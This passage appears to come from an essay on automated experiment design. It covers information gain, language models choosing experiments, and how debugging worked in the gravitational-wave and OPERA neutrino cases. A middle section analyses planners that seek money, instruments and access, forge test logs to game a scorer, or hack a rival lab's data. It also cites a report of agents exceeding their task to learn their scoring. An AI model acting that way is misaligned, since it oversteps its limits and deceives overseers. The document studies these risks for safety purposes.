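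Researchers fill the list of candidate experiments in different ways. Murphy's program chose from 48 templates of meals and insulin doses for the simulated patients, and from 90 patterns of electric current for simulated nerve cells. For chemical reactions, it could set seven quantities, including temperature and acidity, to any value within their ranges. That gives infinitely many candidates, but people had still fixed what could vary and by how much, so all three cases are bounded. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model write new candidate questions at every turn, with no list fixed in advance.

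The formula is the same in all of these cases, so whether the choice is bounded depends on where the candidates come from. An open list is harmless in Twenty Questions because every candidate is a sentence. But a language model proposing experiments for a laboratory could include "borrow the neighbouring group's microscope" or "ask the patients to stop their medication", and the formula would rank these with the rest if given predictions of their outcomes.

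An open list also isn't guaranteed to include the best experiment. Choudhury and colleagues say that searching every possible question isn't feasible, so their method finds only the best of the questions the language model generated.

### Fixed plans and adaptive plans

An experimenter can choose all the tests at the start or choose each one after seeing the earlier results. Rainforth and colleagues write that the second, adaptive approach usually works better because each choice can use those results.

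Suppose a protein loses its shape somewhere between 40 and 48 °C, and each of the eight one-degree intervals is equally likely, so there are three bits of uncertainty. A test at any whole degree shows without error whether the protein has lost its shape at that temperature. An adaptive experimenter tests at 44 °C, then at 42 or 46, then at the middle of the remaining two-degree range. These three tests find the right interval and gain all three bits. An experimenter who must choose three temperatures in advance can do no better than 42, 44 and 46, which narrows the answer to a two-degree range and gains two bits. To be sure of finding the one-degree interval, they would have to plan all seven possible tests.

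Fixed plans can still be quicker. If a test takes a day, someone with seven tubes can run them side by side and finish in one day, while the adaptive experimenter needs three. Adaptive plans also need someone or something to update the beliefs and choose again between tests. Rainforth and colleagues describe a way to avoid most of the delay from this step by training a neural network in advance to choose the next design directly from the results so far.

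Adapting experiments to earlier results only helps if it is done well. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 200 chemical reactions, each following one of 20 known mechanisms. A program had five experiments to identify the mechanism, and in each it could set the starting concentrations of three substances. One fixed plan, which spread its five experiments widely over the permitted ranges, identified the mechanism in more reactions than an adaptive method that learned from earlier results which conditions tended to reduce uncertainty but had no model of the mechanisms. The most accurate method was also adaptive, but it simulated every mechanism under each candidate set of conditions and picked the set with the highest approximate information gain.

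### Language models that choose experiments

Kuroki and colleagues had written down all 20 mechanisms in advance. In many fields, nobody has a list of theories with exact predictions, so several groups have tried using language models to supply the theories and predictions. In the method of Choudhury and colleagues, the language model suggests possible answers to the game and questions to ask, then estimates how likely each question is to get a "yes" if a given answer is correct. An ordinary program then calculates the expected gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

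Across six language models and three categories, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask an informative question. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, identified 93 percent of the animals, up from 45 percent. It identified 70 percent when it was given its own list of candidate questions and told to pick the most informative, so both the list and the explicit calculation helped. The largest drop came when the researchers stopped discarding suggestions that contradicted earlier answers. GPT-4o then identified only 25 percent, fewer than without the method. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) explains this kind of failure: information gain depends on current beliefs, so errors in updating them carry over into later choices of experiment.

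Newer models show a similar gap on biological questions between picking an experiment directly and calculating which one to run. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The models could choose among 16 related experiments, whose results the researchers took from published data and revealed one at a time. The researchers also trained an open model, Ibis0, to give probabilities that match how often hypotheses turn out to be true. When a program used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate the expected gain, its first experiment yielded 0.155 bits on average. Models that picked an experiment directly, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, got at most 0.062 bits, and a random choice got 0.023.

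Ibis0 did no better than the others when it picked directly, so good probabilities were not enough without the calculation. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers measured the bits with a version of Ibis0, which may favour choices made with Ibis0's own probabilities. The calculated choices were only slightly better than Claude Opus 5's when measured by the probability given to the correct conclusion. The comparison also treats every experiment as equally expensive, which is rarely true in a laboratory.

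In the reaction study, Kuroki and colleagues tested ten language models that chose experiments without calculating the gain. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the fixed plan, while GPT-5.4 roughly equalled it. Nearly all the models could tell from the results which mechanisms were still plausible. The weaker ones had more trouble predicting how those mechanisms would behave differently. They also seemed to have more trouble choosing conditions that would reveal the difference, though the evidence for this was less consistent. One model correctly narrowed the question to whether a catalyst's activation was reversible, but then proposed adding more of the reaction's product, which would not directly test this. Telling the models to reason through explicit steps led graders to rate their predictions higher but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

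A language model can also learn to choose well without doing the calculation each time. Kriz and colleagues trained a small model on Twenty Questions about animals and rewarded each question according to its expected gain. The trained model played a game in about 39 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for Choudhury and colleagues' method, and identified more animals. The researchers trained another version on a guessing game about diseases and tested it on simulated conversations with patients, in which a separate model used the answers to make a diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 90.5 to 94.7 percent for skin diseases and from 84.8 to 90.2 percent in other specialties. The gains were four cases out of 95 and five out of 92, so chance could account for much of them.

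None of these studies needed any laboratory equipment, since every experiment was a question, a simulation or a look-up of published data.

### When the true theory is missing

Bayes' rule compares only the theories on the list. Suppose that both of the biologist's theories are wrong and that Test A comes out positive half the time. After 100 runs, the numbers of positives and negatives would differ by about eight on average. A difference of eight gives odds of 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one, in favour of one false theory over the other. Anyone who looked at the record would see the problem at once, because about 46 results would be of the less common kind, and the favoured theory predicts about ten. But the expected information gain is calculated from the same two theories, so it would be close to zero, as if there were almost nothing left to learn.

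A wrong list can also lead the experimenter away from measurements that would show it is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line, where the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. Yeast grows best at around 30 °C and slowly when it is much colder or hotter. An experimenter who assumed a straight line would test only the coldest and hottest permitted temperatures, find slow growth at both, and conclude that temperature hardly matters. Repeating those measurements would make them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

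Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model causes errors both in choosing the data and in interpreting them. They show mathematically that these errors can add up or partly cancel, depending on which data one collects. They propose a score that also rewards experiments resembling the conditions in which people will later use the model, and experiments likely to make the errors cancel. In their tests, this score worked better than information gain alone. For the yeast, it would presumably mean taking some measurements near 30 °C, provided the experimenter knew that those temperatures would matter.

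A more direct remedy is to add theories. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes enlarging the model as the natural response, but somebody has to think of what to add. Murphy uses a language model for this. His program chooses each experiment by approximating the expected gain, then checks whether its best theory predicts the results well enough. If not, it prompts the language model for new theories. In one simulated enzyme reaction, it did this at steps 6 and 15, and one of the theories added at step 15 sharply reduced the error. Across the simulated reactions, the program needed fewer experiments to make good predictions than *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), another system that revises its hypotheses and looks for experiments on which they disagree. For one unusual type of reaction, however, the program's formula was still too inaccurate to pass after 15 experiments, while the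 other system's passed.

The list used in training also affects how well the model plays. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list that contained only mammals, then had it play with all animals. On the training list, "Is it a mammal?" has an expected gain of about zero because the answer is always yes, but it is an excellent question in the full game. Compared with a model trained on a broad list, this model did much worse on animals that weren't mammals. It also did worse on mammals, perhaps because the broad list taught the other model about more kinds of features.

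Murphy's simulated patients and nerve cells are the most relevant cases for the question of steering, because the list of theories could grow while the list of experiments stayed fixed. A system can therefore consider an open-ended range of theories while taking only a bounded range of actions. However, these were simulations, and Murphy had chosen the experiments to suit them. The biologists who worked on *MET15* had no ready-made list of experiments, and they needed a new kind of experiment as well as a new theory.

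## Does planning to learn give an AI reasons to change the wider world?

A new kind of experiment often requires someone to build an instrument, raise money or get permission first. These steps may teach the experimenter nothing by themselves. A planner that scores each step by what it teaches will skip them unless it uses *lookahead*, which means choosing the present step partly for what it makes possible later.

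### Building the magnet

Of the biologist's two tests, Test A has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits and Test B only 0.029. Suppose Test A needs a stronger magnet than the laboratory has, perhaps to pull a labelled protein out of a mixture, and building the magnet takes as long as running a test. The biologist has time for two steps.

| First step | Second step | Expected information gain, in bits |
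|---|---|---|
| Test B | Test B | 0.057 |
| Test B | Build the magnet | 0.029 |
| Build the magnet | Test B | 0.029 |
| Build the magnet | Test A | 0.531 |

A planner that looks only one step ahead, which statisticians call *greedy* or *myopic*, compares 0.029 bits for Test B with zero bits for building the magnet, and runs Test B. It faces much the same comparison at every later step, so it never builds the magnet, and it needs about 28 runs of Test B to gain what it could expect from one run of Test A. A planner that looks two steps ahead builds the magnet straight away.

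The general rule works backwards from the last step. Write V(n, b, s) for the most information a planner can expect to gain in n more steps, where b is its current beliefs and s is the physical situation, including the equipment it has. Then V(0, b, s) = 0 and

V(n, b, s) = max over actions of [expected gain now + average of V(n − 1, b′, s′)],

where b′ and s′ are the beliefs and the situation after the action. With one step left, V is 0.531 with the magnet and 0.029 without it. With two steps left and no magnet, building scores 0 + 0.531, while Test B scores 0.029 + 0.028.

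The formula applies to more than magnets, since s can also include a bank balance or a key to the building next door. Suppose the biologist has ten steps and needs nine of them to get the magnet, mostly to raise money. Ten runs of Test B would gain about 0.25 bits in total, less than one run of Test A, so the biologist still learns more by raising the money and running Test A once at the end. A planner with a long horizon and a free choice of actions therefore has reason to acquire instruments, money and access for the sake of learning, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

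The size of the question limits how much reason a planner has to gather resources. The biologist started with one bit of uncertainty, so no resource can provide more than one bit of information about the question. After using the magnet and running Test A twice, the biologist has about 0.26 bits of uncertainty left on average. If the planner's goal includes any penalty for extra steps, it soon has a reason to stop. A planner asked to find out how cells work would still have more to learn after any realistic amount of time.

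Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, simulated a planner of this kind. A vehicle moves along a line and takes two measurements of a chemical leak to find its source. After the first measurement, wind carries the chemical to the right. A greedy planner generally drove left, where the chemical probably was, and then had to follow it back. The planner with lookahead generally started by driving right, which made its first measurement poor but put it in a good place for the second. After subtracting penalties for running and moving the vehicle, it scored 0.15 on average, compared with 0.07 for the greedy planner.

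In another version, the vehicle also carried a precise sensor, but it could use the sensor only after uncertainty about the source fell below a threshold. The planner with lookahead now drove left first, despite the larger penalty for that move, because a good first measurement could qualify it to use the sensor. It qualified in about 55 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for a plan that fixed both moves in advance, and its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.15.

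This is a small example of a planner working to gain access to an instrument. But it could only choose how far to drive, up to three units in either direction, so it had no way to argue with whoever had written the rule about the sensor.

### Tampering with the sources of information

In their proposal for the Scientist AI, Bengio and his colleagues also warn that when an AI designs experiments to reduce uncertainty, people must guard against its tampering with the sources it gains information from.

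A planner that applies the formula correctly gains nothing from simple forgery. Suppose it considers rigging Test A so that the result is always positive. Because the planner knows about the rigging, it gives a positive result probability 1 under both theories. The result then provides no evidence for one over the other, so the expected gain is zero.

An AI could earn more reward by forging test results if a separate program read the log, assumed that Test A had run normally, and rewarded the AI for the drop in uncertainty. Two forged positives would reduce the recorded uncertainty from one bit to about 0.1 bits, whereas two honest runs would leave 0.26 bits on average. Training on this reward would favour an AI that interfered with the test or the log. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*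 (2026) that agents at OpenAI had gone well beyond their task, apparently to learn how they were scored.

Other kinds of interference can raise the planner's score even when the scoring is flawless. If a rival laboratory has already settled the question, breaking into its computers would yield a full bit of information in a single step. That information would be genuine and would make the planner's beliefs more accurate. The formula has no term for the experimenter's right to the data, just as it has none for a patient's health.

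### Making the world easier to predict

Someone who wants accurate beliefs can also change the world to make it easy to be right about. Bengio and his colleagues mention this as a danger with any AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. In *Interventions in inquiry*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr (2025) uses the same possibility to argue against the view that the best action in an inquiry is whichever one leads to the most accurate beliefs. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between the probability a person gives to a statement and its truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Giving a statement a probability of 0.9 therefore gives an inaccuracy of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

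Carr imagines a biologist who finds an isolated miniature ecosystem whose plants and fungi will change in unpredictable ways. The biologist could watch it and remain unsure about much of its future, or burn it to ash and correctly predict that it will stay ash. If accuracy is all that matters, the biologist should burn the ecosystem.

The same thing happens in more ordinary cases. A person who wonders how likely they are to draw a blue ball from an urn can watch some draws or pour in blue dye. Someone who wants to know where a flock of birds will be next January can study its migration, or build a sanctuary with so much food that the birds are sure to be there.

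According to Carr, people can gain true beliefs by discovering truths or by creating them, and only discovery is valuable to inquiry. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, but the arsonist changed the world to fit the belief.

Defenders of the accuracy view can reply that the arsonist will never learn how the ecosystem would have developed. Carr answers by changing the example so that much of the ecosystem can't be observed, and watching wouldn't settle most of those questions either. Defenders can also say that watching might reveal general laws of biology, which matter more than the details of one ecosystem. Carr then supposes that biologists could learn the same laws from many similar ecosystems. An earlier draft, *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief*, considers the objection that ash is messy and hard to describe in detail. In that case, the biologist can turn the ecosystem into a diamond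 and bury it.

Each change makes the case stranger, and Carr admits that by the end, leaving the ecosystem alone may not seem so important. But the accuracy view requires the fire rather than merely permitting it, and that remains hard to accept.

Carr thinks that adding a new species to an ecosystem to see what happens can be good inquiry, because it changes the ecosystem without changing the answer to the question of what would happen if someone added that species. Carr turns this distinction into a rule that accuracy about a statement counts only if none of the inquirer's available actions would change the statement's chance of being true.

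Carr neither endorses nor rejects the rule, because it has odd results. Under the rule, for anyone able to build the sanctuary, learning how the birds' location depends on what people do would have value, but finding out where the birds will be in January would have no value in itself.

The usual mathematics of experiment design assumes something close to this rule. Huan and Marzouk assume that choosing an experiment doesn't change one's beliefs about the unknown quantity before the result is in. *PASOA* (2024), which presents a method for choosing experiments in sequence, makes the same assumption. This is reasonable for a question about what a gene does. If the biologist burns the yeast, both theories predict ash, so the expected gain is zero.

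The assumption fails if the question is about something the planner can change. Suppose eight different things are equally likely to be growing on a plate by Friday. Sterilising the plate removes all three bits of that uncertainty. So a planner may have a reason to destroy its own experiment if its designers ask it to reduce uncertainty about the plate's future, though not if they ask about the gene.

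Even a question about a fixed fact gives the planner some reason to make its surroundings more predictable. If vibration from traffic is what makes Test B so weak, stopping the vibration might make it nearly as good as Test A. Experimenters routinely remove such disturbances, as Ampère did when he kept the earth's magnetism from affecting his needle. They usually deal with vibration by putting the instrument on a heavy table, but a planner with a free choice of means might get the road closed.

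### A theorem about trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the program acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets, so some mistakes are permanent.

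Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward gets closer and closer to the best it could achieve from wherever it then is. The theorem also needs an assumption called No Heaven: in the true environment, no course of action leads toward almost maximal reward forever. (For the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020, the result holds even without this assumption.)

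For any event, with probability 1, the event either eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Roughly, "inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose performance approaches the best only on average over time.

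The proof relies on the requirement that the agent do well in *every* environment. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a few times and then gives it up for good. In some possible environment that looks the same up to that point, one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that guarantees success everywhere therefore has to keep trying everything. If each try carries a risk of at least ε, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. With a risk of 1 percent per try, the chance of survival is 37 percent after 100 tries and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

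As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether a person could fly by jumping from high enough. The child was bothered by never being able to settle the question, but thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

The theorem implies little about a bounded laboratory. It covers agents with unlimited time and a guarantee for all computable environments. A planner that has five experiments to tell 20 reaction mechanisms apart has no such guarantee and can finish with questions unanswered. If the equipment puts an event out of reach from the start, the theorem holds without anything going wrong, because the event is already inaccessible. Laboratories are also closer to being resettable than most places, because a technician can replace a ruined plate.

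The argument does carry over to events that the permitted actions *can* cause, such as contaminating the whole freezer of yeast strains. An agent of this type would eventually contaminate the freezer unless it first lost the ability to do so. The safety of a limit on actions therefore depends on the worst harm that the permitted actions could cause.

Other planners stop exploring when they expect to gain too little from it. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that weighs expected rewards in the ordinary Bayesian way. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, but there is an even chance that the time never comes. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action. It will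 never find out whether the risky action would have become the better one, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a simulated grid with permanent traps, Mentee did better than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7 percent of steps.

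However, the simulated mentor knew where every trap was, and a scientist working at the edge of current knowledge would be unlikely to know that. The safety also covers only exploration, so Mentee could still end up in a disaster while pursuing reward.

### Would any single restriction be enough?

A short planning horizon removes the reason to build the magnet. Many statisticians already use short horizons for practical reasons. *Greedy* planning, which considers only the next experiment, is simple to set up, as *Optimal experimental design* notes, and it suits projects where the number of experiments is unknown. According to *PASOA*, methods that look further ahead add complexity and don't always perform better. So a short horizon may lose little information when every useful experiment is available from the start, though in the magnet example it loses about nine-tenths.

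People can recover some of that loss by doing the lookahead themselves. They can have a one-step planner calculate how informative Test A would be if the magnet existed, and use the answer, 0.531 bits, to decide whether the magnet is worth building.

But a short horizon doesn't rule out actions with an immediate benefit, such as stealing a rival's results or sterilising the plate. Its effect also depends on what counts as a step. If the planner can write its own actions, "hire an engineer to build the magnet, and run Test A when it arrives" is a single step with an expected gain of 0.531 bits.

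A planner with a fixed set of actions, such as a catalog of approved protocols, can still look far ahead, as Huan and Marzouk's vehicle did. If the set contains no way to raise money or reach another laboratory's computers, those things can't be part of a plan, however far ahead the planner looks. A fixed set protects against more of the problems than a short horizon does, but somebody has to know what every action does, alone and in combination with the others. For example, a permitted concentration of some nutrient might leave a film on a sensor, which then always reads high. If a separate program scores the results, an AI could learn to use that nutrient heavily. A fixed set also prevents the planner from running Test A until someone adds the magnet.

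Bengio and his colleagues propose leaving tampering out of the AI's model of its options. The AI would plan for a hypothetical world that includes neither tampering nor the AI's own computations. If the model contains no way for the AI's actions to affect its code or its score, tampering can't make a plan look better.

The difficulty is that the AI's computer is actually in the laboratory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can affect only through the controller. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. An AI that plans as if it were Alexei has no motive to interfere with its own server, but it also can't foresee doing so by accident. If the server and the incubators share an electrical circuit, the AI might switch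 on all the incubators at once and cut off its own power.

Bengio and his colleagues point out another weakness. If the hypothetical world flatly contradicts the AI's data, the AI gives it a probability of zero. Any probability conditional on that world is then 0/0, so any answer would fit the training objective. Leaving tampering out of the model also doesn't remove the magnet or the money for it, and both are still worth having.

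So none of these restrictions is enough alone. The fixed set of actions helps the most, because it limits what the AI can do whatever its reasons are. A short horizon and a restricted model are more useful as backups, in case somebody approves an action without realising what it makes possible.

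## What do running and debugging an experiment demand beyond designing it?

An experiment's permitted actions are easier to list when it works than when it goes wrong. When the results look odd, whoever runs the experiment has to find where the real equipment differs from the design, without knowing what to look for.

### Putting a system in motion

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright thought that the idea of a cause depends on this kind of physical interference. In 1971 he wrote that the notion of cause is "essentially tied to the idea of action" and therefore, in science, to experiment. Popa explains his reasoning in *Causality, Human Action, and Experimentation*. An experimenter starts with a system that nothing outside is influencing, in a state that will not change unless somebody changes it. The experimenter changes that state, and the system runs on to some end result. An earlier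 event could have set off this process only through an unbroken chain of causes that passed through the state the experimenter changed. Since that state would otherwise have stayed as it was, the chain breaks there, and it is the experimenter who has, in von Wright's phrase, put the system in motion.

The argument holds only if nothing else is getting into the laboratory and the system would not have started by itself. A planner can assume both conditions, but the person running the experiment has to make them true with seals and shields, and then check that these work.

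Von Wright's account has trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate. Vesuvius destroyed Pompeii, but people can't make volcanoes erupt. He answered that the eruption consists of smaller events of familiar kinds, such as stones hitting people on the head. James Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory* that this answer fails for galaxies attracting each other, because the only relevant similarity between galaxies and falling stones is that the same law of gravity governs both. Popa thinks von Wright could have given a better answer, which is that calling something a cause means saying what *would* follow if somebody could produce it, and that this is true or false whether or not anyone ever can.

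If Popa is right that von Wright ties causes only to possible action, then on von Wright's account a machine could reason about causes without moving anything. The account then gives little support to the claim that designing experiments requires steering the physical world, though running them still requires it.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking went further. In *The creation of phenomena* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, he argues that scientists often create the phenomena they explain, though they are usually said to discover them in nature. One of his examples is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes him as saying that he never thought of electrons as created, but did think of the effect as "being created, in a pure state". Sunlight on a tin roof is a mix of colours striking a dirty surface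 in air. With a clean metal plate in a vacuum and light of one colour, physicists could show that the electrons' energy depends on the light's colour and not its brightness.

*Science, Technology and Experiments; The Natural versus the Artificial* accepts that experimenters create phenomena in some sense, but argues that natural and artificial things still differ. Either way, an experiment in a vacuum requires someone to pump out the air and keep it out. This steering is bounded as long as the design specifies which state to produce and the usual methods can produce it.

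### How does anyone know that the apparatus works?

Experimenters usually check that an apparatus works by seeing whether it gives the right result, but they can't do this when nobody knows what the right result is. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the *experimenters' regress* and illustrated it with the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts.

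In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar. He had hung the bar in a vacuum, isolated it from vibration with layers of lead and rubber, and fitted it with crystals that turned its tiny movements into electrical signals. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, writes that Weber's rate of detection was about a thousand times higher than calculations from Einstein's theory suggested. Six other experiments detected no waves.

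Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* explains why Collins didn't think that settled the question. To find out whether detectable waves are reaching the earth, a group has to build a good detector and look. But a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether the waves are there. So a group that found nothing had either refuted Weber or built a bad detector. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

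Collins interviewed the physicists and found that they also judged one another's work by things like personality, the prestige of a university and even nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could decide the matter. Feiten points out that this doesn't follow, because people can use bad criteria when good ones are available.

The regress doesn't arise when success is obvious. Collins also studied a physicist called Harrison, who had great difficulty building a certain kind of laser, even though he had built one before and knew the experts. He kept adjusting it until it worked. *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (Franklin and Collins, 2016) quotes Collins's remark that "the circle was readily broken". Nobody disputed that a laser that could vaporise concrete was working.

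Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that Weber's critics had good reasons for trusting their instruments. They had calibrated their detectors by sending in pulses of known energy, which the detectors picked up. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics had also tried that method on their own data and still found no waves. They had exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors, and had once reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

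Collins answered that calibration assumes an artificial pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. At least one researcher at the time doubted this, because the pulse went into one end of the bar and a wave would act on all of it. On his website, Collins says Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration. He also says he never called the critics irrational. Franklin and Collins still disagree about how to study such episodes, but they write that their dispute is no longer about deep principle.

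Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's, because the failures were too many and too varied to blame on the pulses. But Collins is right that the instrument can't show whether a calibration signal is enough like the real one, so somebody has to judge.

Calibration also keeps debugging from biasing the result. An experimenter who adjusts a gravitational-wave detector until it picks up a known pulse, and then leaves it alone, can learn something from the next signal. They would learn nothing by adjusting it until it showed gravitational waves. Debugging is steering in the full sense, since it aims at a particular reading, but that reading should come from a case where the experimenter already knows the answer.

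Debugging an apparatus can be hard to distinguish from tuning it to give an expected result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo looked for free quarks, which would carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. At first the apparatus showed charges of every size, which fitted neither the theory that free quarks exist nor the theory that all charges are whole multiples of the electron's. Morpurgo moved two metal plates further apart, got only whole-number charges, and reported no sign of quarks. The sociologist Andrew Pickering emphasized that Morpurgo stopped adjusting once the results fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Allan Franklin replied that earlier experiments had strongly supported whole-number charges, so an apparatus that couldn't reproduce them was plainly not working. That justifies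 the adjustment, but stopping there carried some risk, because Morpurgo would also have seen only whole-number charges if he had accidentally tuned out a few real exceptions.

Einstein and the Dutch physicist Wander de Haas measured a ratio that links an electron's magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors when they got the value of 1 that their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and agreed on a different value.

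### Why debugging resists planning

A protocol can cover faults that its writer foresees. For example, it can include an instruction to throw away a batch of growth medium if anything grows in the wells that should be empty. Debugging begins when something happens that the protocol doesn't cover. Once someone understands the fault, they can add it to the next version of the protocol, but that version still won't cover the next unfamiliar fault.

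John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives an example from the web in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*. He once worked at a startup that tested changes to its sign-up pages by showing different versions to different users. Some changes seemed to make a real difference. Then he noticed that the number of daily sign-ups varied in a way he couldn't explain, and he looked through the server's log files. Several times a day, heavy traffic slowed the site down, and this delay affected sign-ups far more than anything the company had tested. (A footnote says that the story is true in outline but that its figures are invented.)

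Some of the company's most impressive earlier results had come from changes in how much users noticed a delay. For instance, swapping two screens could put an extra screen before the slow one, which made the wait less noticeable. The company had concluded instead that users cared more about the content of one of the screens. Its statistics were also wrong because they treated each user as independent, when everyone who arrived during a traffic spike had used the same slow server.

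Nobody had broken the protocol. Biologists studying *MET15* were in much the same position, because their growth tests on yeast had for decades partly measured how well a gas escaped from the culture.

Wentworth says that the large majority of the experiments he has run were like this, and he proposes a general law that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". He adds that people who understand a situation well enough to be sure what they are measuring can usually predict the result, and so learn nothing. This goes too far, because a nurse can be confident that a thermometer measures temperature without knowing whether the patient has a fever. The law is more plausible when the cause affects the measurement through something poorly understood, such as the behaviour of website users.

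Wentworth's remedy is to measure many other things as well. A planner that maximises expected information gain would assign no value to recording the server's speed if none of its theories mentioned the server, but people can easily tell it to record everything it can. A reader of Wentworth's post objected that measuring more variables produces more chance correlations. With a hundred irrelevant measurements and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about five will look significant. Extra measurements are therefore better for suggesting possible causes than for confirming them.

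Testing a suspected cause often requires changing something in the experiment. Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's story about a researcher who tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. The researcher painted the doors to look alike, used chemicals to change the smell, and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the lights in the laboratory, but they still found the door. They could tell where they were from the sound of the floor, and setting the corridor in sand finally stopped them. All of these steps were harmless, but a protocol written in advance is unlikely to have included sand among the permitted materials.

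### Changing a setting

Corrections to an experiment differ in how much of it they change. The most limited ones change a setting that the protocol already allows people to vary, such as temperature or recording length.

One of Weber's settings was the size that a pulse had to reach before it counted. If the threshold was too low, random noise would hide the signal, and if it was too high, no pulse would count. Anyone can list this adjustment in advance, the experimenter has the authority to make it, and it affects nothing outside the analysis. These limits protect the surroundings, but the adjustment can still lead to a false conclusion. Franklin reports that two of Weber's critics, Richard Garwin and James Levine, showed in a computer simulation that choosing the threshold that gave the strongest result could produce a signal where there was none. Weber denied having done this and in 1976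 published results for a range of thresholds.

### Changing the apparatus: a loose cable

Other corrections change the equipment, as when the builder imagined by Yudkowsky and Soares needs stronger magnets. A well-documented real case began with a result that seemed to overturn established physics.

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos were arriving from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, about 60 nanoseconds too early. Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. As the physicist Matt Strassler recounts on his blog, the early arrival suggested that they had travelled slightly faster than light. Light takes 2.44 milliseconds to cover the distance of about 730 kilometres, so the discrepancy was about one part in 40,000.

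In a corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, the physicists Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain what had gone wrong. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time from a satellite receiver on the surface down to the detector's clock. The signal took about 41 microseconds to get there, and the physicists had to allow for this delay. They measured it in 2006, got the same value in 2007, and measured it again in December 2011, three months after the announcement.

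| Measurement | Delay, in nanoseconds | Spread of the readings, in nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 | 3.2 |
| 2011, before reconnecting the cable | 41,068.6 | 6.0 |
| 2011, after reconnecting the cable | 40,994.1 | 3.2 |

A badly connected optical cable reduced the light reaching the receiver at the clock. The electrical signal therefore rose more slowly and took about 73 nanoseconds longer to reach the level that triggered the clock. This made the clock run late, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early.

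The physicists found a second fault as well. The clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. The clock corrected itself every 0.6 seconds, so by the end of each cycle the error had grown to

0.6 s × 0.124 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 74 nanoseconds.

This made some neutrinos look later than they were. CERN said in February 2012 that one fault would have made the original effect too large and the other too small. Correcting only one would therefore have produced another wrong number. With both corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of 7.4 nanoseconds from statistics and about 8 from the equipment, so there was no sign that they had travelled faster than light.

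Before anyone found the faulty cable connection, the OPERA physicists had already repeated the experiment with a better design. For two weeks in the autumn of 2011, CERN sent short, widely spaced pulses so the physicists could match each neutrino to the pulse it came from. This answered doubts about their statistical methods. But they took these data through the same bad connection, as *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out, so repeating the experiment couldn't reveal the fault.

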